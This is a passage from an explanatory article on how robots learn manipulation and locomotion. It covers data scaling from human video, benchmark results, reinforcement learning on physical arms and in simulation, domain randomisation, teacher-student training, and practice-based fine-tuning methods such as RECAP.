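where $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted for each set of tasks. Under such a *power law*, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. A smooth curve lets a company estimate what the next 100,000 hours will be worth before paying for them, which explains much of the excitement. But $L$ measures how far the predicted action lies from a recorded one, not whether the robot finishes the task. Generalist therefore ran physical trials too, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Success rose with pretraining data. The best models, which reached 99% in certain cases, needed all of the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data as well.

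Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1 with about one hour of robot data per task, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model with no pretraining. Those averages match the results for the three tasks it reports separately, which are servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The improvement can't be attributed to more data alone, because GEN-1 also uses reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods at run time. Generalist says some other tasks haven't reached 99%.

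Generalist also reports that GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, folding a box in about 12 seconds where earlier models took about 34. It attributes this partly to learning from experience, and partly to the fact that people wearing a recording device move at a natural speed, whereas teleoperators are slow because they feel no forces and see the scene with a delay. Robots that imitate wearable recordings may therefore work faster than those that imitate teleoperators, although Generalist hasn't separated this effect from that of learning from experience.

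### A million hours of video

Dyna Robotics ran the largest-scale test, training versions of DYNA-2 on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video with the same mix of sources. It then trained each version on up to ten hours of robot data for each of 14 tasks. The mean scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, according to gmagazine's summary of the company's technical report.

The company says that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour, but the score for turning a lockbox key was 0% with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours, then 90% with a million. If all 14 tasks count equally, this one accounts for more than 6 of the 8 points gained between the last two versions. The others improved by only about 2 points each on average, with ten times as much video. Most of them may have been close to the limit of this method, or a difficult step may become possible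 only past some threshold, but one set of 14 tasks isn't enough to tell which.

The error curves show a similar pattern. On new human recordings, the error fell as $D^{-0.0184}$, so ten times as much data cut it by about 4%. On robot recordings that the model had never trained on, the exponent was −0.0713, so the same increase cut the error by about 15%. That 15% is an average from a fitted curve, but most of the measured improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, where the error fell from 0.174 to 0.124.

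The more informative experiment kept the amount of video with estimated actions at 50,000 hours and added video without them. Adding 50,000 hours of it cut the error on robot recordings from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings rose very slightly. By predicting frames, the model seems to have learned something about how objects move that carries over from hands to grippers. When the video with estimated actions totaled 250,000 hours, adding 750,000 hours without them reduced the error much less, from 0.10 to 0.084.

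Whether human recordings help may also depend on the model's pretraining. Experiments that mix human and robot data suggest that a VLA can learn directly from human recordings once its pretraining is diverse enough. If so, human video is more reliable as an addition to a broad base of robot data than as a replacement for it. The main evidence against this is DYNA-2, which used no robot data in pretraining.

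For now, that evidence depends on the company's word because, as topicqueue points out, Dyna ran and scored its own tests and has released neither the model nor the data. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, since 27 of the 39 tasks in the robot recordings come from a public dataset. Dyna Robotics has also corrected one of its claims. It first announced that DYNA-2 completed tasks 1.55 times as often as its predecessor. In the correction, which it described as a minor text change, the company gave both models a 99.9% success rate and applied the 1.55 figure to how often the results met customers' quality standards.

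### Small changes that still cause failures

The tests so far changed the room and the objects and left the tasks alone. Simulated benchmarks can change one thing at a time. VLABench trains a policy on ten tasks with 500 demonstrations each, then changes the surface textures, the instructions or the categories of object. RoboCasa365 places robots in thousands of generated kitchens and includes multi-step tasks that never occur in training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports these success rates:

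| Success rate, % | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| VLABench, as in training | 65.4 | 75.6 |
| VLABench, new textures | 44.9 | 62.6 |
| VLABench, changed instructions | 48.2 | 55.8 |
| VLABench, new object categories | 38.2 | 53.0 |
| RoboCasa365, single-step tasks | 39.6 | 80.2 |
| RoboCasa365, multi-step tasks seen in training | 7.1 | 57.1 |
| RoboCasa365, multi-step tasks not seen in training | 1.2 | 32.1 |

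New textures lowered π0.5's score by about 20 points and the newer model's by 13, even though they don't change where anything is or how the arm should move. A person picking up a cup would hardly notice a different pattern on the table. Changed instructions lowered π0.5's score by about 17 points and the newer model's by about 20.

In RoboCasa365, the model that tidied strangers' bedrooms completed about one in a hundred of the unseen multi-step tasks. In a new home, it does a familiar job among unfamiliar things, but an unseen multi-step task is a different job, and the variety in data from 100 places apparently helped little with that. The newer model scored 32.1%, more than twice the best earlier score of 14.9%, so progress has been quick.

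Both models learned the benchmark tasks from simulated demonstrations before being tested, so some of the brittleness may come from that narrow extra training rather than from the pretrained model. But success rates were low on RoboDojo, a broader benchmark that also tests precision, memory and open-ended instructions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* had the highest average success rate of the ten models compared, at 13.9%, and its rate for open-ended instructions was 3.6%. Xiaomi has published the model and its evaluation scripts, so others can check these figures, which they can't do for GEN-1 or DYNA-2.

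### How far robot data lags behind text

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He calls the lack of comparable data in robotics a 100,000-year data gap, and argues that engineers should first use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to collect data while they work.

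A hundred thousand years is roughly 880 million hours, and Dyna's million hours are just over a thousandth of that. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in November 2025, collecting the rest would take about 1,700 years.

Generalist's announcement of GEN-0 nevertheless carries the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", and Dyna's co-founder Jason Ma argues that action data is scarce but "video is everywhere". An hour of video does hold far more raw information than an hour of reading, and a robot that only has to fold laundry doesn't need the equivalent of the whole internet. But much of that information is repeated from frame to frame, and in Generalist's own comparisons, quality and diversity mattered more than volume. The Xiaomi results support Goldberg on one point, since the robot-specific part of the data still ran to thousands of hours.

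### The people who do the recording

Someone has to be present for each of these hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, 100,000 hours of handheld recording equal about 55 years of one person's full-time work, and 500,000 hours equal nearly 280. The extra labor may be lower where people wear a device during work they would have done anyway, and higher once failed recordings, travel and setup are included.

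Generalist says it collects data with thousands of devices in homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world, and that several outside partners organise the collection. The recordings range from specified tasks to people doing whatever they like. The company trains models on different partners' data and uses the results to tell the partners what to record next. Dyna also gets some of its video from data partners. Xiaomi reports that its data covers more than 1,700 scenarios, from households to industrial sites.

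Software has taken over more of the labelling than of the recording. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a vision-language model labelled more than 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks by describing what changed in each short clip, which would have been infeasible by hand. But people still divided the recordings into steps for the smaller set that taught the robot to follow ordinary instructions, and they wrote the instructions for more than 1,000 hours of that set.

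## What have robots learned without demonstrations?

A robot that learns by reinforcement needs a score for its attempts instead of a recorded demonstration. If a sensor or a program can supply the score, the robot can in principle practise for hours with nobody present. Google's robotics researchers spent years testing this on physical arms. Other groups moved the practice into simulators, where it is much faster and a fall can't damage the robot.

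### Seven arms and their bins

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven robot arms practise picking objects out of bins. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and one over-the-shoulder camera. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the gripper holding something above a certain height. Each earlier step reduced the reward by 0.05, which favoured quick grasps. To check the outcome, the arm dropped the object back into the bin and software checked whether the camera image changed, so nobody had to judge the attempts.

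The method is a form of *Q-learning*, which uses a value function that takes the action as an input too. $Q(o,a)$ is the estimated total reward if the robot makes move $a$ now and acts as well as it can afterwards. For each recorded move, training pulls this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a'),$$

where $o'$ is what the robot senses one step later and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In words: a move is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best move that can follow it. Over many updates, the credit for a successful lift spreads back to earlier moves, such as nudging an object away from the wall of the bin. The arm has too many possible moves to compare them all, so the program samples 64, keeps the 6 with the highest $Q$, samples another 64 near those and acts on the result.

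The update works for any recorded move, whichever version of the policy made it, so old attempts stay useful. This matters because each attempt takes time. The arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, and a policy trained on these alone picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. The arms then made another 28,000 attempts with the policy as it was learning, which raised the rate to 96%. An earlier system from 2016, which considered only the next grasp, reached 78% in the same test after 900,000 attempts.

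Those last 28,000 attempts added less than 5% to the data but removed more than two thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts let the policy quickly correct moves it had wrongly rated as promising. DAgger similarly collects data in the situations that the current policy gets into.

The arms learned some new behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. They pushed blocks apart before gripping one, knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to lift, and let go of a slipping object to grip it again. But people wrote the script that started the practice, because purely random movements would hardly ever have earned a reward. The script made randomised but sensible grasps, which succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. People also supplied about 1,000 training objects and changed the ones in the bins every four hours during the working day.

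### From one task to twelve

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to 12 tasks, such as lifting a toy carrot or putting an object in a particular section of a divided plate. Software can't check such outcomes just by detecting movement, so people had to define them. They spent about half an hour per task filming successes and near misses, then went on labelling images from the robots' own attempts, about 5,000 images per task in total. A classifier trained on the labels scored the attempts. A motorised hinge tipped the objects back into the starting bin, so the arms could run day and night.

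Over 16 months, the arms made nearly 800,000 attempts. Each took about 25 seconds, including the reset, for a total of roughly 5,600 robot-hours. The 2018 paper gives 800 robot-hours for its 580,000 grasps, or about five seconds each, so the two totals may not count the same things. The final policy's success rate averaged 58% across the 12 tasks, ranging from 29% for lifting a box to 89% for lifting any object.

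In about 635,000 of the attempts, the task was to lift any object. The system learned the rarer tasks largely by reusing those attempts. If the arm picked up a toy sausage, the attempt also counted as a success at lifting a sausage, and if it picked up a carrot, the attempt counted as a failure at lifting a sausage. A separate policy trained on all the successful sausage lifts, but without the failures borrowed from other tasks, succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 39% for the shared policy.

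The system could also learn new tasks, including some with soft materials. The arms succeeded at picking up a cloth 92% of the time after about 21,000 attempts, and at laying it over an object 79% of the time after about 9,000.

These results now look dated because the method only works if the robot sometimes succeeds by luck. The arms' initial script lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and lifted, which worked about 10% of the time. If a task needed five independent steps in a row, each with the same 10% chance of working, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. A single arm makes about 3,300 attempts a day, so it would need about a month to get its first reward, even if the longer attempts took no extra time. Kalashnikov and colleagues eased the problem by using policies for easy tasks to explore harder ones, but that only helps when an easy task happens to lead to the hard one.

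Demonstrations solve this problem because a policy that has copied people can complete the whole task some of the time before it practices, so practice has successes to reinforce. For handling objects, copying people and then practicing has largely replaced practice from scratch, as in Amin and colleagues' laundry robot.

### Twenty minutes in the park

Walking is easier to start learning, because almost any leg movement shifts the body a little, and the robot can get a graded score within seconds. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without demonstrations or simulated practice. It learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces: foam mats, a memory-foam mattress, a deep layer of bark, a lawn and a hiking trail. The team repeated the test on the mats four times, and it worked every time.

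The reward has two terms,

$$r = r_v - 0.1\,\omega^2,$$

where $r_v$ is 1 while the robot's forward speed lies between a target and twice that target, and lower outside this range, and $\omega$ is how fast the robot turns. Even this simple formula went wrong at first. It measured forward speed along the robot's own body, and a robot that pitches onto its head is moving quickly in the direction it faces, so the robot dived. Smith and colleagues then measured speed parallel to the ground instead.

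The robot learned with an existing method related to Google's. While it walked, a laptop updated the value function 20 times between actions, so the robot learned more from each moment of experience. Updating so often on so little data tends to make the estimates too optimistic, but standard techniques for keeping a network's values in check prevented this.

The 20 minutes don't include the work people did beforehand. They limited each joint to a narrow range around a standing posture, and in simulation the robot made no progress without that limit. They also used the simulator to tune other design choices. A policy from an earlier project put the robot back on its feet after a fall, and a person picked it up and moved it when it was about to leave the training area. The robot also trained separately on each surface, so each surface had its own policy.

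Walking robots now rarely learn by practicing in the real world, because simulation produces more experience in the same time. Smith and colleagues cite a group led by Nikita Rudin that ran many copies of a simulated four-legged robot in parallel and collected 80 hours of experience in 20 minutes. The resulting policy then walked on the physical robot. Another group trained a single policy for the A1 to handle many kinds of terrain, using about four and a half months of simulated experience that takes a day to generate.

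### Training for a world the simulator gets wrong

No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy trained in only one can come to depend on its errors. *Domain randomisation* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each wrong in a different way, in the hope that reality will fall within the range they cover.

The best-known example is a five-fingered hand from OpenAI, which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained entirely in simulation. They first adjusted the simulated hand to match measurements of the real one. Then they listed the things the simulator might still have wrong, such as friction, the size and weight of the cube, the delay before a command takes effect, and the lighting and camera positions in the rendered images. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws a value for each item $i$ on the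 list from a range with lower end $\phi_i^L$ and upper end $\phi_i^H$:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H).$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over all these draws,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\!\left[\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi_\theta, \lambda \Big] \right].$$

The policy doesn't receive the values of $\lambda$, so it has to find movements that work across the whole range or infer the cube's properties from how it responds.

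Choosing the ranges by hand is tedious. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide from the start, it may never learn anything. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Every range began at a single value. From time to time, the program set one item to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. The policy faced a *curriculum*, a sequence of training situations that get harder as it improves. By the end, the simulated cubes were between 4.9 and 6.6 cm wide, and gravity varied from about 60% to 140% of its true strength.

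Randomisation's effect is clearest in the network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomisation, its average error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

### What the hand could do

A standard program worked out the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle, and the policy controlling the hand learned only to carry them out, by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The policy was rewarded for each bit of progress towards the next position, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The best policy trained for months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

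The test sequence had 43 moves, as difficult as solving a fully scrambled cube. Each policy made ten attempts on the real hand.

| Training | Source of the cube's face angles | Average moves completed | At least half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, ranges set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Two weeks, automatic ranges | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
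| Months, automatic ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The first two rows offer a fair test of automatic ranges because those policies had the same training time and computing power. The automatic method doubled the number of moves, but neither policy got halfway. The policy in the third row did far better, but it also had much more computing power and months of further work, during which engineers improved the simulator and changed the network. Its 20% success rate is two successes in ten attempts, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces while cameras tracked its position.

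The policy has a memory that carries information from one moment to the next, and it used this to adjust to the cube in the robot's hand. In simulation, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the policy slowed down again. They could also read the cube's size from the memory with more than 80% accuracy, although they hadn't trained the policy to store it. The paper describes this as learning at test time. It is adaptation within an attempt rather than self-improvement, because the policy doesn't change and the memory is cleared before the next attempt.

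### The teacher and the student

Randomisation makes learning harder because the robot has to act without knowing the friction or shape of the ground beneath it. But the simulator has both values, and teacher-student training uses them.

The first stage trains a *teacher* policy by reinforcement learning and gives it the simulator's exact state $s$, including things that no sensor on the robot could measure. This makes the task much easier to learn. The second stage trains a *student* policy, which receives only the kind of noisy readings $o$ that the physical robot will have, to output the same actions:

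$$\min_{\pi_{\text{student}}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \big\rVert .$$

Only the student runs on the robot. The second stage, training the student, is behaviour cloning with the teacher program as the demonstrator. It can also use DAgger, because the teacher can label every situation the student reaches in the simulator. Akkaya and colleagues used the same method to copy the hand's skill from an old network into a redesigned one.

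Learning from a teacher shares one problem with learning from human demonstrations, because the teacher can use information the student doesn't have. If the teacher lifts a foot because it has the exact height of the next step, a student without a camera can't learn when to do the same. The student can only use clues from recent sensor readings, such as a foot having just hit something.

The two stages can determine whether a robot learns to walk at all. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) trained the same network for a four-legged robot with and without a teacher, using the same reward. Without a teacher, it never learned to balance and walk. The practice terrain also mattered. When the simulator picked hills, steps and stairs at random, many were too hard, and the robot fell before it could learn much. A curriculum that matched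 the terrain to the robot's current ability gave clearly higher success rates in tests.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (*Learn to Teach*, 2024) point out that the usual scheme discards all the experience the teacher gathered. They instead train the teacher and student together. The teacher does all the acting, and the simulator stores a noisy version of every state beside the exact one so that the student can learn from the same records. Because the student never acts during training, it sees only situations the teacher got into, which is the classic weakness of cloning. Wu and colleagues still report results comparable to the two-stage method on simulated benchmarks, and they also applied their method to Cassie, a two-legged robot.

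Researchers have since used the method on a humanoid robot. According to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, the robot crossed sand, gravel, wet grass, slopes and stairs that weren't part of its training, and changed its gait to keep its balance when researchers pushed and pulled it. The demonstration is impressive, but the article doesn't include how often the robot fell, so it can't support a comparison with other methods.

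### How human motion comes back in

A robot rewarded for forward speed can learn many gaits, including some that are ugly or hard on its motors. Smith and colleagues found that restricting the robot's joint ranges was enough to produce natural-looking steps, but they note that earlier projects needed reward formulas with ten or more terms to get the desired motion. A person has to devise each term and balance it against the others.

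A recording can replace much of that list. Wu and colleagues describe the general recipe, which is to score the robot by how close it comes to a recorded movement, for example

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t - s_t^{*} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^*$ is the recorded state at time $t$. For many humanoids, the recording is of a person walking, dancing or getting up from the floor, with the poses adjusted to the robot's proportions. Such a recording contains no motor commands, and the robot's weight and joints differ from a person's. The robot still has to find out by trial and error how to reach each pose without falling over.

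A humanoid that learns to dance by copying a person's movements still depends on a demonstration, even though it learns to control its body through reinforcement learning. A video of it dancing is therefore good evidence that simulated practice can produce balance and coordination, but not much evidence that the robot discovered how to dance by itself.

### Why walking has gone further than handling objects

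Part of the reason is that walking is easier to simulate than handling objects. A walking robot touches the world mostly with its feet, and the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body, which engineers can measure once and reuse. A hand touches an object in several places at once, and a small difference in friction decides whether the object slips. The simulated Rubik's cube had 26 pieces that could press and catch on each other, and Akkaya and colleagues write that they had no way to model the real cube accurately. A shirt is even harder to simulate because it can bend almost anywhere. Simulated cloth can be good enough to generate folding demonstrations, as in *FoldNet++*, but there a prewritten program specified where to grip.

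Walking also needs less perception than handling objects. The A1 in the park used no camera. It sensed only its joints, its motion and the contact of its feet, so it didn't matter that a lawn and a carpet look different. A robot that tidies a kitchen has to recognise the cup, and if it practises in simulation, somebody has to model the cup, the kitchen and enough variations of both. Randomising what people keep in their cupboards is harder than randomising the lighting.

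Rewards are also easier to define for locomotion than for household tasks. Onboard sensors can measure speed twenty times a second, and the same formula works on grass and gravel. "Put the shopping away" needs a definition of success for each item, and the robot may go thousands of time steps before it receives any reward. Language models can now draft some of these formulas, but the simulator must still be able to compute the outcome.

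A walking robot can also recover from many mistakes. If a foot lands badly, the next step can correct for it, whereas a robot that drops an egg can't undo the damage. These explanations are all plausible, but none of the experiments above measured how much each one contributes.

The contrast has limits. MT-Opt's arms learned to lay a cloth over an object by practicing with real cloth, without a model of it, and the OpenAI hand did something few people can do with one hand. More recently, the Swiss company Flexion Robotics, which Rudin co-founded and runs, has been trying to extend simulated practice to whole errands. In *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages, climb stairs*, Jacobs describes a humanoid that, after a single instruction to fetch a parcel, used the stairs and a lift, unpacked the parcel and put its contents in a drawer, without anyone steering it.

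Flexion's robots practise separate skills in simulation, such as opening doors, climbing stairs and carrying things. A second model selects which skill to use next, and it learned the usual order of such steps from videos of people doing everyday tasks. This system therefore also uses human recordings, but for the plan rather than the movements. The account describes one demonstration of the system and gives no success rate, so it is weaker evidence about handling objects than the result for the hand, which completed the sequence in two of ten attempts.

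## How does practice improve a robot that people have already taught?

A robot can first learn a task from demonstrations, then improve through practice. Amin and colleagues write that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time, as fast as a person, is very hard. They try to make the robot faster and more reliable with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), the method used to train the laundry robot's policy, π*0.6.

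A policy that copies all of a robot's own attempts learns to repeat the robot's mistakes. If it copies only the successful attempts, it learns nothing from the failures and still picks up any mistakes made along the way to success. RECAP trains the policy on all the data but labels each action as good or bad, so engineers can prompt the policy for only good actions at run time.

### RECAP, one step at a time

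RECAP starts from a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several types of robot. Amin and colleagues fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as folding T-shirts, and let it practise. In some episodes, an operator watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble. Afterwards a person marks every episode as a success or a failure, and the reward formula from the first section assigns −1 for every step and a large penalty at the end of a failure.

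These episodes train the value function, a separate, smaller network that receives the same camera images and instruction. For each moment of a finished episode, the recording shows how many steps remained until success, or that the episode failed. Amin and colleagues scale these results by the length of the task's longest episode, so that they all lie between −1 and 0, and sort them into 201 bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and training makes the correct bin $b_t$ as probable as possible:

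$$\min_\phi \; -\sum_t \log p_\phi(b_t \mid o_t, \ell).$$

The value of a situation is the average over the bins,

$$V(o_t, \ell) = \sum_b p_\phi(b \mid o_t, \ell)\, v(b),$$

where $v(b)$ is the result that bin $b$ stands for. With bins, the network can represent a situation that will probably end well within a minute but might end with the shirt on the floor.

The advantage compares two of these values, 50 steps (one second) apart:

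$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t).$$

Here is one action worked through with invented numbers. Suppose the longest episode lasts 10,000 steps and a failure counts as −10,000. The gripper is about to take hold of a sleeve. The value function gives an 80% chance of finishing in another 3,000 steps and a 20% chance of failure, so the value in steps is

$$0.8 \times (-3{,}000) + 0.2 \times (-10{,}000) = -4{,}400.$$

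One second later, the gripper has a firm hold. The estimate is now a 90% chance of finishing in 2,950 steps and a 10% chance of failure, for an average of −3,655. The advantage is −50 − 3,655 + 4,400 = +695. The robot is hardly ahead of schedule, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the lower risk of failure. If the sleeve had slipped instead, raising the risk of failure to 30% and the remaining time to 3,050 steps, the advantage would have been −785. The slip would get this negative score even if the robot recovered and finished the fold.

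Amin and colleagues then choose a cutoff for each task so that, in general, about 40% of the practice data lies above it. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded often but worked slowly, they raised the cutoff until only about 10% did. With an invented cutoff of +100, the firm grip gets the label "Advantage: positive" and the slip gets "Advantage: negative". The policy receives these words as text, in the same way as it receives its instruction. Writing $I_t$ for the label, training minimises

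$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell).$$

Both terms are ordinary behaviour cloning, the first without the label and the second with it. In practice, Amin and colleagues get the same effect by leaving out the label 30% of the time. While the robot is working, the label is always set to "positive". The value function isn't used at that point, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

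Another invented example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose 30% of the recorded actions in some situation are quick regrasps and 70% are slow ones, and 80% of the quick regrasps and 20% of the slow ones are labeled positive. Quick regrasps then make up 0.24 out of 0.38, or 63%, of the positive actions. A policy that has learned these proportions will choose the quick regrasp 63% of the time when the label is "positive", instead of 30%.

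Engineers can push further in the same direction. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, the improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o, \ell) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $I$ is the positive label. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the 63% in the example, and $\beta = 2$ gives 87%. Amin and colleagues mostly use 1, because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive. No value of $\beta$ helps with a grasp that has zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since the formula multiplies by that probability.

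Every action an operator takes during a correction gets the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. This treats the operator as an expert, much as DAgger does. That is reasonable when the operator pulls a shirt back from the edge of the table, but it also labels the operator's hesitations as good.

Each new round adds to the data from all previous rounds on that task. The value function and the policy are then trained from their pretrained versions rather than from the last round's. Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift, in which repeated fine-tuning moves a policy away from sensible behaviour. The gains therefore carry over through the recorded episodes rather than the network's weights. A round took an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, according to the version of the paper that Amin and colleagues presented at a robotics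 conference in July 2026.

### What the practice rounds achieved

The table gives the amount of practice and the main result for each task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises when the robot fails less often or works faster. The baseline for throughput is the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task, before any practice.

| Task | Practice episodes | Result |
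|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300, all autonomous | Throughput up 50% |
| Box assembly | Two rounds of 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled by the second round |
| Eleven types of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | One round of 414 autonomous and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
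| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 | 97% success |

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that robots can improve from their own attempts, because no operator corrected them in either round. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robots faster. Amin and colleagues explain that useful corrections became hard to give as the robots approached the operators' speed.

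Throughput on box assembly improved less steadily, falling after the first round and doubling only after the second. If the experiment had stopped after one round, the method would have seemed not to work. By the end, the robots folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit, and most of the remaining failures came from running out of time.

The strict folding test started from a flat shirt in a position where the earlier policy often failed. Amin and colleagues say that the robots reached 97% entirely through reinforcement learning, without corrections or extra demonstrations. But the appendix to the 2025 version of their paper contradicts this, listing about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with corrections for this test. The test shows that RECAP can remove a particular bad habit with a modest amount of data, but it isn't reliable evidence that the robots did so without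 corrections.

The conference version adds a direct test of what autonomous practice contributes. A policy trained on demonstrations and corrections, but without the autonomous episodes, did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than the full method. It isn't clear which corrections this policy used, since the T-shirt rounds described elsewhere in the paper had none. Amin and colleagues report that whether corrections or autonomous practice helps more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

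The labelling trick matters too. Amin and colleagues tried two established methods on the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions with more weight and bad ones with less, produced a robot that succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. A version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small, restricted steps, hardly improved on the robots' starting policy.

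All of these tests took place in the same setting as the practice, so they don't show how far the gains carry over to another table or another espresso machine. In longer runs outside the comparisons, one robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The run in the new home is encouraging, but the unpractised policy wasn't run in the same home, so the effect of practice there is unknown.

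### Thirty-three hours on top of tens of thousands

The T-shirt robots completed 600 practice episodes, each limited to 200 seconds, for a total of at most about 33 hours of folding. This practice increased throughput by 50%, even though it lasted well under 1% as long as the pretraining demonstrations.

The gains from practice depended on the earlier training. None of the comparisons removes the pretraining, but a policy that couldn't already fold a shirt some of the time would have had few good actions to label. Demonstrations supplied the ability to fold, and practice made the folding faster and more dependable. Amin and colleagues similarly say that demonstrations define new behaviours, coaching refines the strategy, and the robot's own experience perfects the result.

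Amin and colleagues say their system isn't fully autonomous, because it relies on people throughout practice to judge whether each attempt succeeded, correct the robot and reset the task. For T-shirts, people judged 600 folds and put out a new garment after each one. The researchers also call their way of finding new solutions relatively naive, since it relies on randomness in the policy and on what operators show it during corrections.

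### Learning while a person stands by

RECAP collects a batch of episodes, retrains a policy with billions of parameters, and repeats. HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), instead trains a small policy while the robot is working. It begins with demonstrations of one task, typically 20. The robot then practises, with a person taking over when necessary, and the policy keeps training on a mix of the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts.

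The method is related to Google's Q-learning and trains two networks. The *critic* estimates $Q(o,a)$, the value of an action in a given situation, and the *actor* is the policy, which learns to output actions that the critic rates highly. The method uses the operator's corrections as further examples of actions and their consequences, whereas DAgger trains the policy to copy them. If the operator's rescue was slow, the critic can learn to rate a faster one higher.

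*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits systems of this kind with learning tasks that involve delicate contact, such as insertion, within hours of robot time. Researchers still build on the method because it needs little data. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, adapts it to five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, again with 20 demonstrations and a person correcting the arm through a hand controller.

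A HIL-SERL policy learns quickly, but it learns only one task and recognises objects with a standard image network, so it has none of a VLA's experience with other tasks. Several newer methods try to learn as quickly while keeping the VLA.

### Adding a small correction to every action

One option is to freeze the VLA and train a *residual policy*, a small network that adjusts its actions. If the VLA outputs $a_{\text{VLA}}$ and the small network outputs $\delta$, the robot executes

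$$a = a_{\text{VLA}} + \lambda\,\delta(o).$$

Engineers choose the number $\lambda$, which limits how far the residual policy, a small network, can move the arm away from the VLA's action. If the VLA brings a plug to within a few millimetres of a socket, the residual policy only has to learn the last few millimetres of the movement.

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a three-stage method called Probe, Learn, Distill. The frozen VLA first makes some attempts, which train a critic. A residual policy then learns through practice. Finally, the VLA and residual policy together can produce successful episodes for the VLA to copy through supervised learning. This last stage, *distillation*, works like the teacher-student training from simulation.

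Distillation removes the need to keep a separate residual policy for each task. Without it, a company with 50 residual policies for 50 tasks has to store them all and switch between them. A VLA that has copied all 50 can do the tasks by itself. People don't have to record the new demonstrations, but a person or an automated system still has to score the practice that produced them.

### Choosing the noise

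Another option leaves even the VLA's outputs alone. A diffusion or flow policy turns random noise $z$ into an action chunk, and in the usual set-up, fixing the noise fixes the action. If the operators differed on which sleeve to grip first, some values of $z$ lead the gripper to the left sleeve and others to the right.

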